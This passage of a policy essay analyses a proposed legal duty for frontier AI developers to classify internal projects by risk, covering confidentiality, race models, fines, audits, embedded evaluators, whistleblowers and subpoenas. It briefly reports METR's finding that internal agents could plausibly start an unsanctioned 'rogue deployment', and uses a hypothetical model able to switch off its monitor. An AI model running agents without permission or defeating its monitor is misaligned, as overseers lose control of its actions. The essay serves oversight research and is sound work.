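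Under these conditions, even an honest company has reason to write as little as the law allows. Legislators could forbid officials to use classification reports in contract disputes or purchasing decisions. Companies would have more reason to trust this ban if the reports went to an independent regulator rather than to a department that buys their models. The ban shouldn't stop officials from acting on a real danger, but officials and companies would sometimes disagree about whether a case involved one.

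### How knowledge of rivals can make a race more dangerous

Disclosure could also harm everyone else if companies respond to what they learn about their rivals by taking fewer safety precautions. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out a simple mathematical model of this.

In the model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between zero and some maximum, and then chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with a probability equal to its team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everybody. When a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 minus its "enmity", so at an enmity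 of 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams have an enmity of 1, the maximum capability is 2, and the teams' capabilities are 1.5 and 1.2. Suppose also that both teams know this. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.6, it would score 1.5 − 0.6 = 0.9, and the follower could beat it with a safety level just below 0.3. The follower would accept the 70% risk of disaster because losing is worth nothing to it. The leader therefore cuts its safety level to 0.3. The follower could then win only by taking no precautions, and would gain nothing from that. The leader wins, with a 70% chance of disaster.

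If each team knew only its own capability, then in the model's equilibrium each would choose a safety level of half its capability. The leader would choose 0.75, and the chance of disaster would be 25%.

Knowledge of capabilities can also make the race safer. If the capabilities were 1.6 and 0.4, the follower couldn't win even with no precautions. A leader who knew this would choose complete safety, while one who didn't would choose a safety level of 0.8 and run an unnecessary 20% risk.

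The formulas average these outcomes over every possible pair of capabilities. For two teams, they give the following chances of disaster.

| Case | Teams know nobody's capability, even their own | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enmity 1, maximum capability 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Enmity 0.5, maximum capability 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Making capabilities public raises the danger in the first case and lowers it in the second, where the teams are less hostile and skill matters less relative to cutting corners. Both cases are safest when no team knows any team's capabilities, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that AI research was close to that state, because nobody knew how hard the problem was. A company that tests its models every day is no longer in that state, whether or not it reports to a regulator.

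The 2013 model leaves out luck, since the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck through a number called decisiveness, which sets how much a small lead matters. In its formula, a team that scores 0.3 higher than its rival wins 57% of the time when decisiveness is 1, 86% when it is 6, and more than 99% when it is 20.

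Adding luck to the race changes the conclusion about information. When decisiveness is low, small leads seldom settle the race, so cutting corners gains a team little. Public information is then safer than private, because teams that discover a wide gap compete less. Public information is more dangerous only when decisiveness is high, because teams that discover they are close then have a strong reason to drop their precautions. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with an enmity of 0.9 and a maximum capability of 1.44, public information becomes the more dangerous at a decisiveness of 6. The difference can be small, though, even with no luck at all. For the same enmity and maximum capability, the 2013 formulas give a risk of about 49% with either private or public information.

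Historical examples suggest that both disclosure and secrecy can intensify a race. When the Soviet Union publicly launched Sputnik in October 1957, the two space programmes were close, and the United States rushed to launch its own satellite within four months. In the race to build long-range missiles, real capabilities were secret, and the US Air Force believed Soviet boasts of a large lead. By 1961, when the Americans discovered the mistake, they had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four. These cases illustrate the model but don't test it, though the missile race suggests that secrecy can lead a company to race against a rival project that doesn't exist.

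Frontier AI companies are probably in the more dangerous part of the model. Amodei describes them as rarely more than a few months apart, and Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be high when a new technology is an iteration of an existing one. That is a reason not to publish every company's projects and capabilities. Confidential reports don't raise the same problem, because rivals learn nothing from a report that only the regulator sees.

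Neither model includes a regulator, however. If a regulator enforced a minimum level of safety, a company that found a rival close behind couldn't respond by dropping below it, so publicity would be less dangerous. Both basic models also assume that only the winner can cause a disaster. When Emery-Xu and colleagues make the risk depend on the loser's precautions too, the race becomes more dangerous, because each team's own caution does less to reduce the overall risk. This version seems closer to AI, where a model could escape from a company in third place.

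### Rules that keep reports confidential

In California, only staff with a specific need to know may see companies' confidential reports on internal use, according to the text of SB 53 on Counsel Stack, a legal research site. The statute also exempts these reports, incident reports and whistleblower reports from the state's public-records law. Officials may share incident and whistleblower reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after strongly considering the risks to trade secrets and security. That provision doesn't mention reports on internal use, so a company has somewhat less reason to fear that those will reach the Pentagon.

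When a developer publishes documents under SB 53, it may redact whatever it must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It has to describe the redactions, justify them as far as it can without revealing the secret, and keep the full version for five years. New York exempts incident reports from its public-records law, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026).

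Under a federal requirement, regulators could use Exemption 4 of the Freedom of Information Act, which lets agencies withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial information. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. The owner doesn't have to prove that release would cause substantial competitive harm. Most of Heron's entry would probably qualify, but the Act doesn't authorize agencies to withhold information from Congress, and a congressional committee can leak it. Companies may also argue that their trade secrets are property under the Constitution.

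Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires authorities to protect trade secrets and source code, and to request only the data they strictly need to assess risk. It also lets them share confidential information with regulators outside the EU under suitable agreements, so even a company that trusts EU regulators must consider who else could see its report. Some risk classifications are public, however, because Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of general-purpose models with systemic risk, subject to the protection of trade secrets.

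Delaney and colleagues would put the evidence on insider threats in a confidential annex of the report. They don't think confidentiality alone justifies withholding important safety information from a regulator with the legal authority to see it. This rule is sensible because without it, a company could redact the evidence that its risk level was wrong.

Confidentiality would also keep these reports from officials in states without their own frontier AI laws. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes that New York use an existing financial-regulatory platform to share them securely with other states, which would spare each state the expense of building its own channel. But each additional state would give more people access to the reports, and many states would have nobody able to interpret the evidence. It might be better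 to share the risk levels with every state and the evidence only with states that have the staff to use it.

### METR's trial of negotiated disclosure

In early 2026, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI let an outside group, METR, study their internal models, though no law required it. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) had set out a plan to assess each company as a whole and combine the results into a public assessment of the industry. METR negotiated the agreements with the companies with help from a law firm, Neal & Leroy (2026), and published the result in May as its first Frontier Risk Report.

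METR's *Progress Report March* (2026) describes access to the companies' most capable internal models and to non-public information about how staff used them. METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment" (a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission), but couldn't hide a large one from an active investigation. The trial shows that an assessor can tell the public something important about internal models without revealing how the companies built them.

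The process was slow and restrictive, however. *Total research transparency would be nice* (Cotra, 2026) gives a first-hand account of running it. METR had to work out its argument about risk in advance and write only questions with an obvious connection to misalignment. For example, it asked whether models reasoned in a form that people couldn't read, and all four companies answered that theirs did not. It couldn't ask a company for a detailed description of its training process, which might have revealed a problem that nobody had thought of. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the companies' answers before METR received them.

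The companies could also redact information at their discretion. For months, only a few people at METR could see and discuss all of the evidence. When METR could talk to more of its peers, they raised many new considerations.

The terms of METR's later reviews of Anthropic varied. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed their October review or redacted any part of it, but made no redactions. In November, METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative for them, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

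This is the best available evidence on what a frontier developer considers worth hiding, and it supports treating levels and evidence differently. However, it is only one company's choice, and Anthropic is more open than most. As a useful safeguard, the terms also gave METR the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted something and whether METR's findings depended significantly on it. SB 53 requires developers to describe their redactions, but it doesn't require anyone independent to confirm whether the hidden part would change a reader's mind. A classification law could give that job to the regulator.

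The companies took part voluntarily and could decline next year. A legal duty would remove that choice, but officials who can compel answers might get even more guarded ones than METR did.

### The case for total transparency

After running the trial, Cotra argued that complete openness would be much better. The idea comes from *Plan A*, a proposal by the AI Futures Project for the United States and China to regulate frontier AI jointly. Roughly speaking, everyone could see anything that any AI researcher could see, and could run the same experiments. Model weights and customers' data would remain protected.

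Outsiders would not have to guess in advance which facts mattered, and they could discuss what they found with anyone from the first day. Checking compliance would be nearly trivial, because people could look. If a company followed the letter of a rule but violated its purpose, researchers at competing companies could publicly object. Cotra thinks these researchers have perhaps the most relevant expertise and the best incentives. A company would also find it much harder to train a model with a hidden loyalty to its makers and then sell it to governments.

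Under such a regime, nobody would need a classification report to learn that Heron existed, but a regulator might still want risk levels to decide which projects to examine first.

Cotra concedes that governments would have to force some of the world's most powerful companies to give up extremely valuable intellectual property, and that the United States would lose a large part of its lead over China. Cotra thinks the likely result is a more limited system of outside audits, and works on building one at METR.

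The race models add another objection to total transparency, which is the purest form of their public-information case. If two companies are close and a small lead decides everything, each would see exactly how close the other was. *Plan A* avoids some of this danger because it combines openness with an agreement to regulate. Imposing openness on companies that were still racing would be much riskier. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can obstruct agreements to regulate by making trust harder to build. *The IAEA Solution*, another theoretical model, finds that rivals can sometimes reduce the danger with a pact in which the leader shares some discoveries and the follower gives up one kind of technology.

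Still, a confidential system hides danger from many of the people best able to recognise it. Kokotajlo and Ball, quoted in Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI*, argue that careful regulation is impossible if even many experts have no idea what companies are building. METR's experience supports them, because many new ideas appeared once more people could discuss the evidence. METR also wrote in November that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed its early warning threshold. Outside experts can't fully judge that disagreement without the redacted evidence.

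The argument is weaker for other parts of a classification report. Experts don't need Heron's November launch date to judge whether its monitor works. And some secrecy protects neither companies nor the public. Forlini reports that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the White House's decision not to publish its testing framework "baffling". A regulator could publish its criteria for risk levels without revealing anything about a company's projects.

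To review the evidence itself, a regulator could recruit a larger group of outside experts than METR was allowed to consult, and bind them to confidentiality. The experts should be able to ask open questions and discuss the answers with one another from the start. The group would have to exclude current employees of rival companies, who may understand the evidence best. Recently retired researchers and academics could supply some of that expertise, but the field changes within months, so their knowledge would soon be out of date.

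## How the duty could be enforced

Outside experts can review only what a company gives the regulator. The law therefore needs a way to detect when a company has withheld or distorted part of its classification, and it has to deter companies from doing so.

### Four ways to break the duty

Heron could be the subject of four different breaches:

1. The developer leaves Heron off its list.
2. The developer lists Heron but rates it Medium when the criteria make it High.
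3. The developer files an accurate entry in February but sends no update in May, when engineers let the model launch training runs.
4. The developer never tests whether Heron can defeat its monitor, so nobody at the company knows that the rating should be higher.

An omission is easy to prove once somebody finds the project, because the regulator can check whether the company listed it. A low rating is harder to challenge, since the company can call it an honest judgement. Avoiding a test is the hardest breach to punish, because everything in the company's report may be true.

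### When a fine is large enough

Many people at AI companies would follow the law without any threat of a fine, but the law also has to work on the others. Consider a company that weighs only money. An honest High rating costs the company C, the price of the extra precautions and delay. If the company rates the project lower, it saves C but risks a fine of F. Let p be the chance that a regulator detects the breach and proves it. The company expects to lose p × F by cheating, so it rates the project honestly when

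C ≤ p × F

Suppose a project uses $100 million of computing power, and a High rating requires monitoring that costs another 20%, as OpenAI's does. C, the amount a company saves by avoiding that rating, is then $20 million. If the fine, F, is $1 million, no probability of detection, p, is high enough to deter the company, because even a company certain of being caught would pay $1 million to save $20 million. If the fine is 3% of revenue and the company earns $50 billion a year, F is $1.5 billion, and p must be at least 20/1,500, or about 1.33%.

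That is harder to achieve than it sounds, because p includes proof as well as discovery. If there is a 10% chance that anybody notices a low rating, and then a 20% chance that the regulator can prove a breach, p is 2%. Regulators also rarely impose the maximum fine. If the company expected a fine of $75 million, a twentieth of the maximum, it would cheat unless p was at least 27%.

A law could also make the company hand over what it saved. With a $1 million fine added to the $20 million in savings, a company that got caught would lose $21 million, and p, the chance of getting caught, would have to be about 95% to deter it. Repayment seems fair, but it is a weak deterrent by itself, because a company with any real chance of escaping detection still comes out ahead on average. Regulators also can't take back a lead over competitors that the company gained by skipping a delay.

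### The maximum fines in force

| Law | Maximum fine | Lowest p that deters one breach, if C is $20 million and revenue is $50 billion |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | $1 million per violation | None |
| New York, RAISE Act | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | None |
| EU AI Act, for general-purpose models | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | 1.33% |

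Under the text of SB 53 from AGORA, only the attorney general can sue for California's fine, and the amount depends on the severity of the violation. The statute doesn't specify how to count violations. If four misleading quarterly summaries count as four violations, the maximum fine for a year is $4 million. In New York, the same four summaries could lead to $10 million in fines if the last three count as later violations. Both totals are well below $20 million.

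California lawmakers cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million to meet opponents' concerns, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. They also exempted false statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances. The exemption sensibly protects honest mistakes, but it also makes companies less likely to be penalized for under-classification, because the current thresholds are so vague that many low ratings look reasonable.

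The EU can fine a company for negligence as well as for intentional breaches. It can also fine a company that gives the European Commission incorrect or incomplete information when it asks for information, or that refuses access to a model for evaluation. These powers would be a much better basis for the proposed duty than California's, but they apply only where the AI Act does, and it is unsettled whether the Act covers models used only inside a company.

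A fine based on revenue may be too small to deter companies with lower revenue. A developer with $600 million in revenue would face a maximum fine of about $18 million, less than the $20 million it could save. This case is plausible because AI companies often spend heavily long before they earn much. Legislators could instead set the maximum at a multiple of what the company saved. If the fine were 50 times the saving, p would need to be 2% for companies of any size.

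Aydogan (2026), in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*, writes that the White House's task force presented reporting as a national security obligation but specified no penalties or enforcement mechanism. A company that sells to the government might still expect to face consequences for ignoring the federal demand for incident reports.

### Reputation, lawsuits and the people who decide

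A company caught by a regulator can lose market value as well as paying a fine. Suppose that investors value a developer at $500 billion and that news of a hidden project would cut this by 1%, or $5 billion. A p of 0.4% would then deter the company from hiding a project to save $20 million, even with California's small fine. The 1% is an assumption, but the example shows that publicity could easily matter more than the fine. If classification reports are confidential, however, the public may never hear about a false one. The law could let the regulator announce proven violations while keeping the reports secret.

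There is some evidence that companies value being the first to disclose bad news. Hoefer notes that Anthropic told the government about its model's visa applications before the task force demanded such reports. But the company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and the applications had done little harm. A company might behave differently if disclosure meant suspending its most valuable project.

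Lawsuits add another possible cost. If Heron injured somebody, the victim's lawyers could cite a low risk rating as evidence that the company was careless or hid the danger. The Trump administration has embraced legal liability as a way to enforce AI safety. In *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, Eastland (2026) expects this to cause conflicts over who pays. Liability deters small harms better than catastrophes, though, because a company can't pay out more than it owns. It also doesn't apply to a dangerous project that happens to hurt nobody.

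The formula also treats the company as a single person. A manager whose bonus depends on finishing a project may assign its rating, while shareholders would pay the fine. A penalty that is large relative to C may therefore have little effect on whoever chooses the rating. This is the main reason for making an executive sign the report.

### Lower penalties for companies that report themselves

*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) shows how to give people who have broken a rule a reason to admit it without weakening the rule. The penalty for those who confess should be about equal to, or slightly less than, the penalty they could expect on average if they kept quiet.

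If the fine for failing to update an entry is $100 million and the chance of detection is 5%, a company that breaks the rule and stays silent expects to lose $5 million. If it can report itself and pay $4.9 million instead, confessing is slightly cheaper. This option barely lowers the expected cost of breaking the rule, so companies have almost as much reason to comply as before. The regulator no longer needs to investigate the companies that confess, and cautious companies will prefer a modest, certain payment to a small risk of a huge fine.

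The discount for confessing shouldn't eliminate the penalty. Otherwise a company could hide Heron for as long as secrecy was useful and then confess without consequence. The discount should also end when an investigation starts. If a company could still get it after an auditor's arrival had raised the chance of detection from 5% to 90%, the company would have no reason to confess earlier.

Reducing the fine for companies that report their own lapses suits late updates especially well. In a large company, somebody will eventually discover in July that an engineer changed a model's permissions in May and nobody updated the project's entry. If admitting this brings the full fine, the company may quietly correct the entry and hope that nobody compares the dates. With a reduced fine, the company would have a reason to report the delay, and the regulator could ask what the model did during those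 two months.

### How a reporting rule can discourage testing

Mandatory disclosure can reduce the information available if companies can choose not to collect it. *Quality Testing and Disclosure* (Matthews and Postlewaite, 1985) makes this argument about sellers who can secretly test their products.

For example, a product might be equally likely to be good, and worth $100 to buyers, or bad, and worth $20. When disclosure is voluntary, buyers who see no test result can't tell whether the seller skipped the test or is hiding a bad result. They can't safely pay the average of $60, because then a seller could test in secret, charge $100 for a good product, and sell a bad one for $60 without disclosing the result. Buyers therefore assume that any product without a result is bad and pay $20 for it. The seller then has a strong reason to test, since a good result raises the price to $100.

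Now suppose the law makes sellers disclose every test they run. Buyers can then infer that a seller with no result to show hasn't run a test, and they pay $60. Testing would bring in $100 half the time and $20 the other half, which also averages $60, but the seller would have to pay for the test and so is better off not testing.

An AI company could make the same calculation about Heron. Suppose a $500,000 test has a 25% chance of showing that the model is High, a classification that would cost the company $20 million. The expected cost of testing is then $5.5 million, which is the price of the test plus a quarter of the $20 million. If untested projects count as Medium and Medium costs nothing extra, the company saves all of this by not testing.

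SB 53 has a milder form of this flaw, because a developer has to summarise only "any assessment" that it makes. The framework requirement partly fixes this, since a developer is liable for the usual fine if it doesn't follow its own framework. But the developer could lawfully promise one general review a year and never ask whether Heron can switch off its monitor. The ban on misleading statements wouldn't necessarily help, since a company that hasn't run a test can truthfully say it has no evidence of a problem.

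A duty to assess would remove most of the advantage companies gain from not knowing a project's risks. The law could require companies to assess every listed project each quarter, and again before giving a model a permission such as launching training runs. They would have to submit the results, favorable or not. Anthropic accepts part of this idea. Its June framework would require developers to test their most capable models for catastrophic risks and engage external evaluators. But a duty limited to the most capable models would leave out a project like Wren, the small model from the earlier grid that could change shared code.

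The regulator also needs a rule for projects that a company hasn't tested properly. If an untested project automatically counts as High, Heron's developer would pay $20 million if it didn't test the project and expect to pay only $5.5 million if it did. The rule would give companies a reason to test, as suspicious buyers do in the voluntary market. For small projects, a short checklist could satisfy the duty. Otherwise, the rule would force companies to put expensive precautions on hundreds of harmless experiments.

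Some companies would still run weak tests. An assessor might give the model too little time or withhold its usual tools, and then report that the model failed to do anything dangerous. Legislators could address this by having the regulator set minimum conditions for each kind of test and by requiring companies to record the tests they abandoned.

### What each kind of evidence can reveal

| Source of evidence | Project left off the list | Rating too low | No update | Avoided assessment |
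|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing records | Yes, if the project is large | Rarely | Sometimes, if its computing use jumps | No |
| Audits | Only if the auditor can look beyond the list | Yes | Yes, from access logs | Yes, if the law specifies the tests |
| Embedded evaluators | Often | Yes | Often | Yes |
| Employees | Yes | Yes, including whether it was deliberate | Yes | Yes |
| Subpoenas | Only if the agency knows what to ask for | Yes, including whether it was deliberate | Yes | Yes, if staff discussed it in writing |

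Each source also depends on the others to some extent. For instance, an agency can use an employee's tip to decide what to subpoena, and an auditor can use a gap in the computing records to decide where to look.

### Computing records

Companies record which jobs run on which chips so that they can schedule work and bill for it. A regulator could add up the chip-hours that a company reports for its listed projects and compare the sum with the company's total. A developer with 100,000 chips has about 219 million chip-hours available each quarter. If the listed projects account for 150 million, and the chips weren't idle, the company would have to explain the other 69 million.

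That gap would be about the size of a frontier training run. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a run of 10²⁶ operations takes roughly 69 million chip-hours, which would occupy all 100,000 chips for 29 days. A company couldn't pass that off as a rounding error. The three researchers in the earlier example, who discovered a cheap training method on a tiny model, might have used a few thousand chip-hours, which is too few to show up in any reconciliation.

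Computing records show how much computing a company did but very little about how dangerous the work was. A dishonest company could also record Heron's hours under a harmless project. This would be harder if the company rented its chips and the regulator got the totals from the cloud provider, but the provider may not know what its customer's jobs do. Records of access and permissions, which come from different systems, are more useful for discovering that Heron gained new powers in May.

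### Audits, and who pays for them

An auditor can examine a sample of projects in depth. Suppose a company rates 190 of its 200 projects Medium or Low, and has deliberately under-classified one of those 190. An auditor who picks 20 of them at random has a 10.5% chance of including that project. If the fine is $1.5 billion, a sample of three would deter the company, because the chance of including the project would be 1.6%, above the 1.33% threshold. This assumes that the auditor always recognises a false rating and the regulator imposes the full fine. If the auditor recognises only one in four false ratings, the sample would have to include 11 projects. With a $1 million fine, the company would profit from cheating even if the auditor examined all 190.

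Auditors need definite claims to check. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of auditing AI companies is premature because the companies don't make standardised claims about risk that anybody can cleanly verify or refute. There is also no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. A classification report would help with the first problem but not much with the second. Checking that Heron has no access to security settings could take an auditor an afternoon, while checking that its overall risk is Medium could take months and still end in disagreement.

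METR's reviews of Anthropic show that an outside reader can check whether a company's evidence supports its risk assessment. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the section of Anthropic's February risk report that dealt with automated research, and found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. METR thought a survey about how people used the model provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its sample size and the way it framed its questions. Under a classification duty, a finding like that should be enough for the regulator to demand better evidence or raise the project's risk level, but it would be a poor basis for a fine because it doesn't show that the risk was high.

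The more awkward problem is that companies often choose and pay their auditors. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested an alternative over two years with 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, where state rules required the plants to commission environmental audits. Under the usual system, auditors hired by the plants reported that only 7% exceeded the limit for particulate emissions. Independent measurements put the share at 59%, which means the ordinary audits exposed at most about one violating plant in eight.

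Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned about half of the plants to a different system, in which each plant's auditor was chosen at random and paid a fixed fee from a central pool. Other technicians repeated a random sample of the measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate. Auditors under this system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met a pollution standard. The plants then reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, with the biggest reductions at the plants that had polluted most.

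This evidence is unusually strong because random assignment rules out the possibility that honest auditors happened to work for cleaner plants. But the plants got the reforms as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each part contributed. AI audits would also be harder to check than pollution audits. A second technician can measure a chimney's emissions again and compare the numbers, but two careful assessors may honestly rate Heron differently. A regulator could still recheck the factual parts of an audit, such as which models have permission to launch training runs, and base part of the auditors' pay on how accurately they recorded those facts.

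### Embedded evaluators

An evaluator embedded in the company could learn from casual conversation about a project that isn't on any list, whereas an auditor who visits once a year sees what the company has prepared. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo hopes to do embedded evaluation itself, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but the point about timing seems right.

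When Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators in September 2026, Amodei said they would check that the company follows its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess both finished models and how models are trained. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reports that on October 15 the company began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, another evaluator, and the consulting firm Accenture. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees received company equipment and desks in Anthropic's offices.

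OpenAI has started with a narrower arrangement. In November, it signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Goodfire and Transluce. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of partners but argues that the pilot falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised. Apollo will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether training rewarded models for subverting their developer, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it has happened during internal use, and whether monitors would detect the reasoning behind it. METR's alignment assessment covers OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far.

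These terms are better suited to finding a project that a company rated too low than one it didn't report. If OpenAI had a model like Heron outside the run that METR is studying, METR would have no particular reason to come across it. The earlier trial with four companies, which led to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, had the same limitation, because an assessor who asks for a company's most capable model largely depends on the company to identify it.

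In the voluntary pilot between OpenAI and Apollo, Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how this limits its conclusions. OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. These terms are reasonable for a voluntary pilot, but a classification law would need a separate channel so that an assessor who heard about a dangerous project from an engineer could tell the regulator straight away, without the company's consent.

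Critics also doubt that evaluators can be independent of the companies that grant them access. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and close social ties to AI companies, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. An accountant with similar ties might have to withdraw from an audit. METR acknowledges the ties and says it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some AI company employees.

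A further problem is that evaluators may be paid by the companies they evaluate. Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't hold its shares or depend on it financially, yet it will pay Accenture. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. Anthropic adds that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. The Gujarat experiment suggests that a central fund and random assignment would be worth the effort, although qualified evaluators are so scarce that there might be few to assign.

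METR's record partly answers these doubts. Social ties evidently didn't stop it from publicly criticising Anthropic's risk assessments in May and again in November, over the early warning threshold. But nothing compelled Anthropic to change its assessment. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to Amodei's comparison with the supervisors who work inside banks, because those supervisors have an effect only when serious government penalties back them up. Embedded evaluators can raise p in the formula a great deal, but somebody else has to supply F.

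### Employees who report violations

The company's employees are the people most likely to know about all four breaches. An engineer knows that Heron exists and may have been in the meeting where a manager decided to postpone a test. Evidence from employees can also prove that a low rating was deliberate, which a computing record almost never can.

Existing reporting rules have so far revealed less than voluntary disclosure. GovAI notes that the public learned about recent AI incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators, AI companies themselves and the companies their agents had breached. These sources are good at noticing events outside the company, but not projects that have caused no incident, so employees matter more for the classification duty than for incident reports.

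SB 53 bars frontier developers from retaliating against a "covered employee" who tells the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues about a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who reported the problem. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

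Covered employees include only people responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who merely uses Heron might not qualify, and lawmakers removed contractors from the protections before the bill passed. Other employees can still use California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of legal violations. But leaving Heron out of a quarterly summary may not currently be illegal. If a statute required a complete list of projects, the omission would clearly be illegal, and more employees could safely report it.

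Whistleblower protection may not be enough to persuade somebody to risk a lucrative career. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects in cases with sanctions above $1 million. The same share of California's maximum fine of $1 million would be $100,000 to $300,000, which is probably small compared with what a senior AI researcher could lose. For a $75 million fine, it would be $7.5 million to $22.5 million. Such rewards could attract weak claims as well as good ones, so the agency would need staff to sort them.

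### Subpoenas

Once an agency suspects a breach, it can subpoena the company's emails, test results and drafts of the classification. These may show that the company first rated a project High, then changed it to Medium after calculating what the High rating would cost.

American agencies already have some power to enforce such a duty. In October 2026, the Federal Trade Commission confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, as CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The agency had opened an investigation that summer into possible violations of consumer protection law, and reportedly asked for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later in October, it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Axios's *The FTC is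 demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*.

The investigation shows that a government doesn't need a special AI law to obtain internal safety records. But the FTC is relying on its power over unfair or deceptive practices, which is better suited to policing false promises to customers than to overseeing a model no customer has heard of. The agency also seems to have started from safety incidents that were already known. It would have had trouble writing a useful subpoena about Heron in May, three months before the model did anything that might attract attention. A compulsory list of projects would help here too, and regulators could investigate a company that filed a false one.

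### Reclassification and a signature

A regulator that disagrees with a company's risk rating could raise it, as British inspectors can in effect do with laboratory experiments, and require the matching precautions from that day. It may not need to impose a fine, and it wouldn't have to prove that anybody acted in bad faith. This would be the right response to a dispute like the one between METR and Anthropic over the warning threshold, where well-informed people disagreed about difficult evidence.

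Reclassification alone is a poor deterrent. A company caught under-classifying a project would only have to obey the law from then on, and it would keep whatever it had saved before the regulator noticed. The regulator could reduce that gain by raising the level provisionally within days and letting the company argue for the old one afterwards. A mistaken increase could cost an honest company millions, however, so the company should have a quick appeal to somebody outside the office that made the decision.

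To deter deliberate breaches, the law could require a senior executive to sign the report. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after accounting scandals at companies such as Enron, requires the chief executives and finance chiefs of listed companies to certify their financial reports. An executive who wilfully certifies a report knowing that it's false can go to prison for up to 20 years. Having to sign makes it harder for executives to say that nobody told them, and encourages them to demand similar assurances from the managers below them.

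To cover all four breaches, the executive could certify that the list is complete, that the permissions match the company's access logs, that staff carried out every required assessment, and that the report includes all results pointing to a higher risk level. These are facts, whereas a statement that every project has the correct risk level would be mostly an opinion, and a prosecutor could rarely prove that the signer didn't believe it. The statement about assessments is particularly important because, without it, personal liability could make executives prefer not to know what a test would show.

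### Relief for companies that come forward

According to Emergent, the White House's task force urged in November 2026 that companies be given liability relief, initially for 12 months. Officials thought the existing standards for taking action might be outdated and might discourage companies from sharing information. The article is inconsistent about the day of the meeting, which is another reason to treat its details with caution.

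Kaplow and Shavell's argument supports some relief of this kind, but relief matters only to a company that fears a penalty, and the task force's October demand didn't mention one. The FTC's investigation does give companies something to fear, so they might well report more if promised that doing so wouldn't add to their legal trouble. A complete exemption would go too far, for the same reason that letting companies confess without any penalty would.

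The reported relief is also tied to incidents, so a company that realised in June that it had under-classified Heron, before anything had gone wrong, might get no benefit from admitting it. A classification law could offer the largest discount for admitting the error before an incident, when the regulator can still prevent harm, a smaller one after an incident, and none once investigators have asked about the project.

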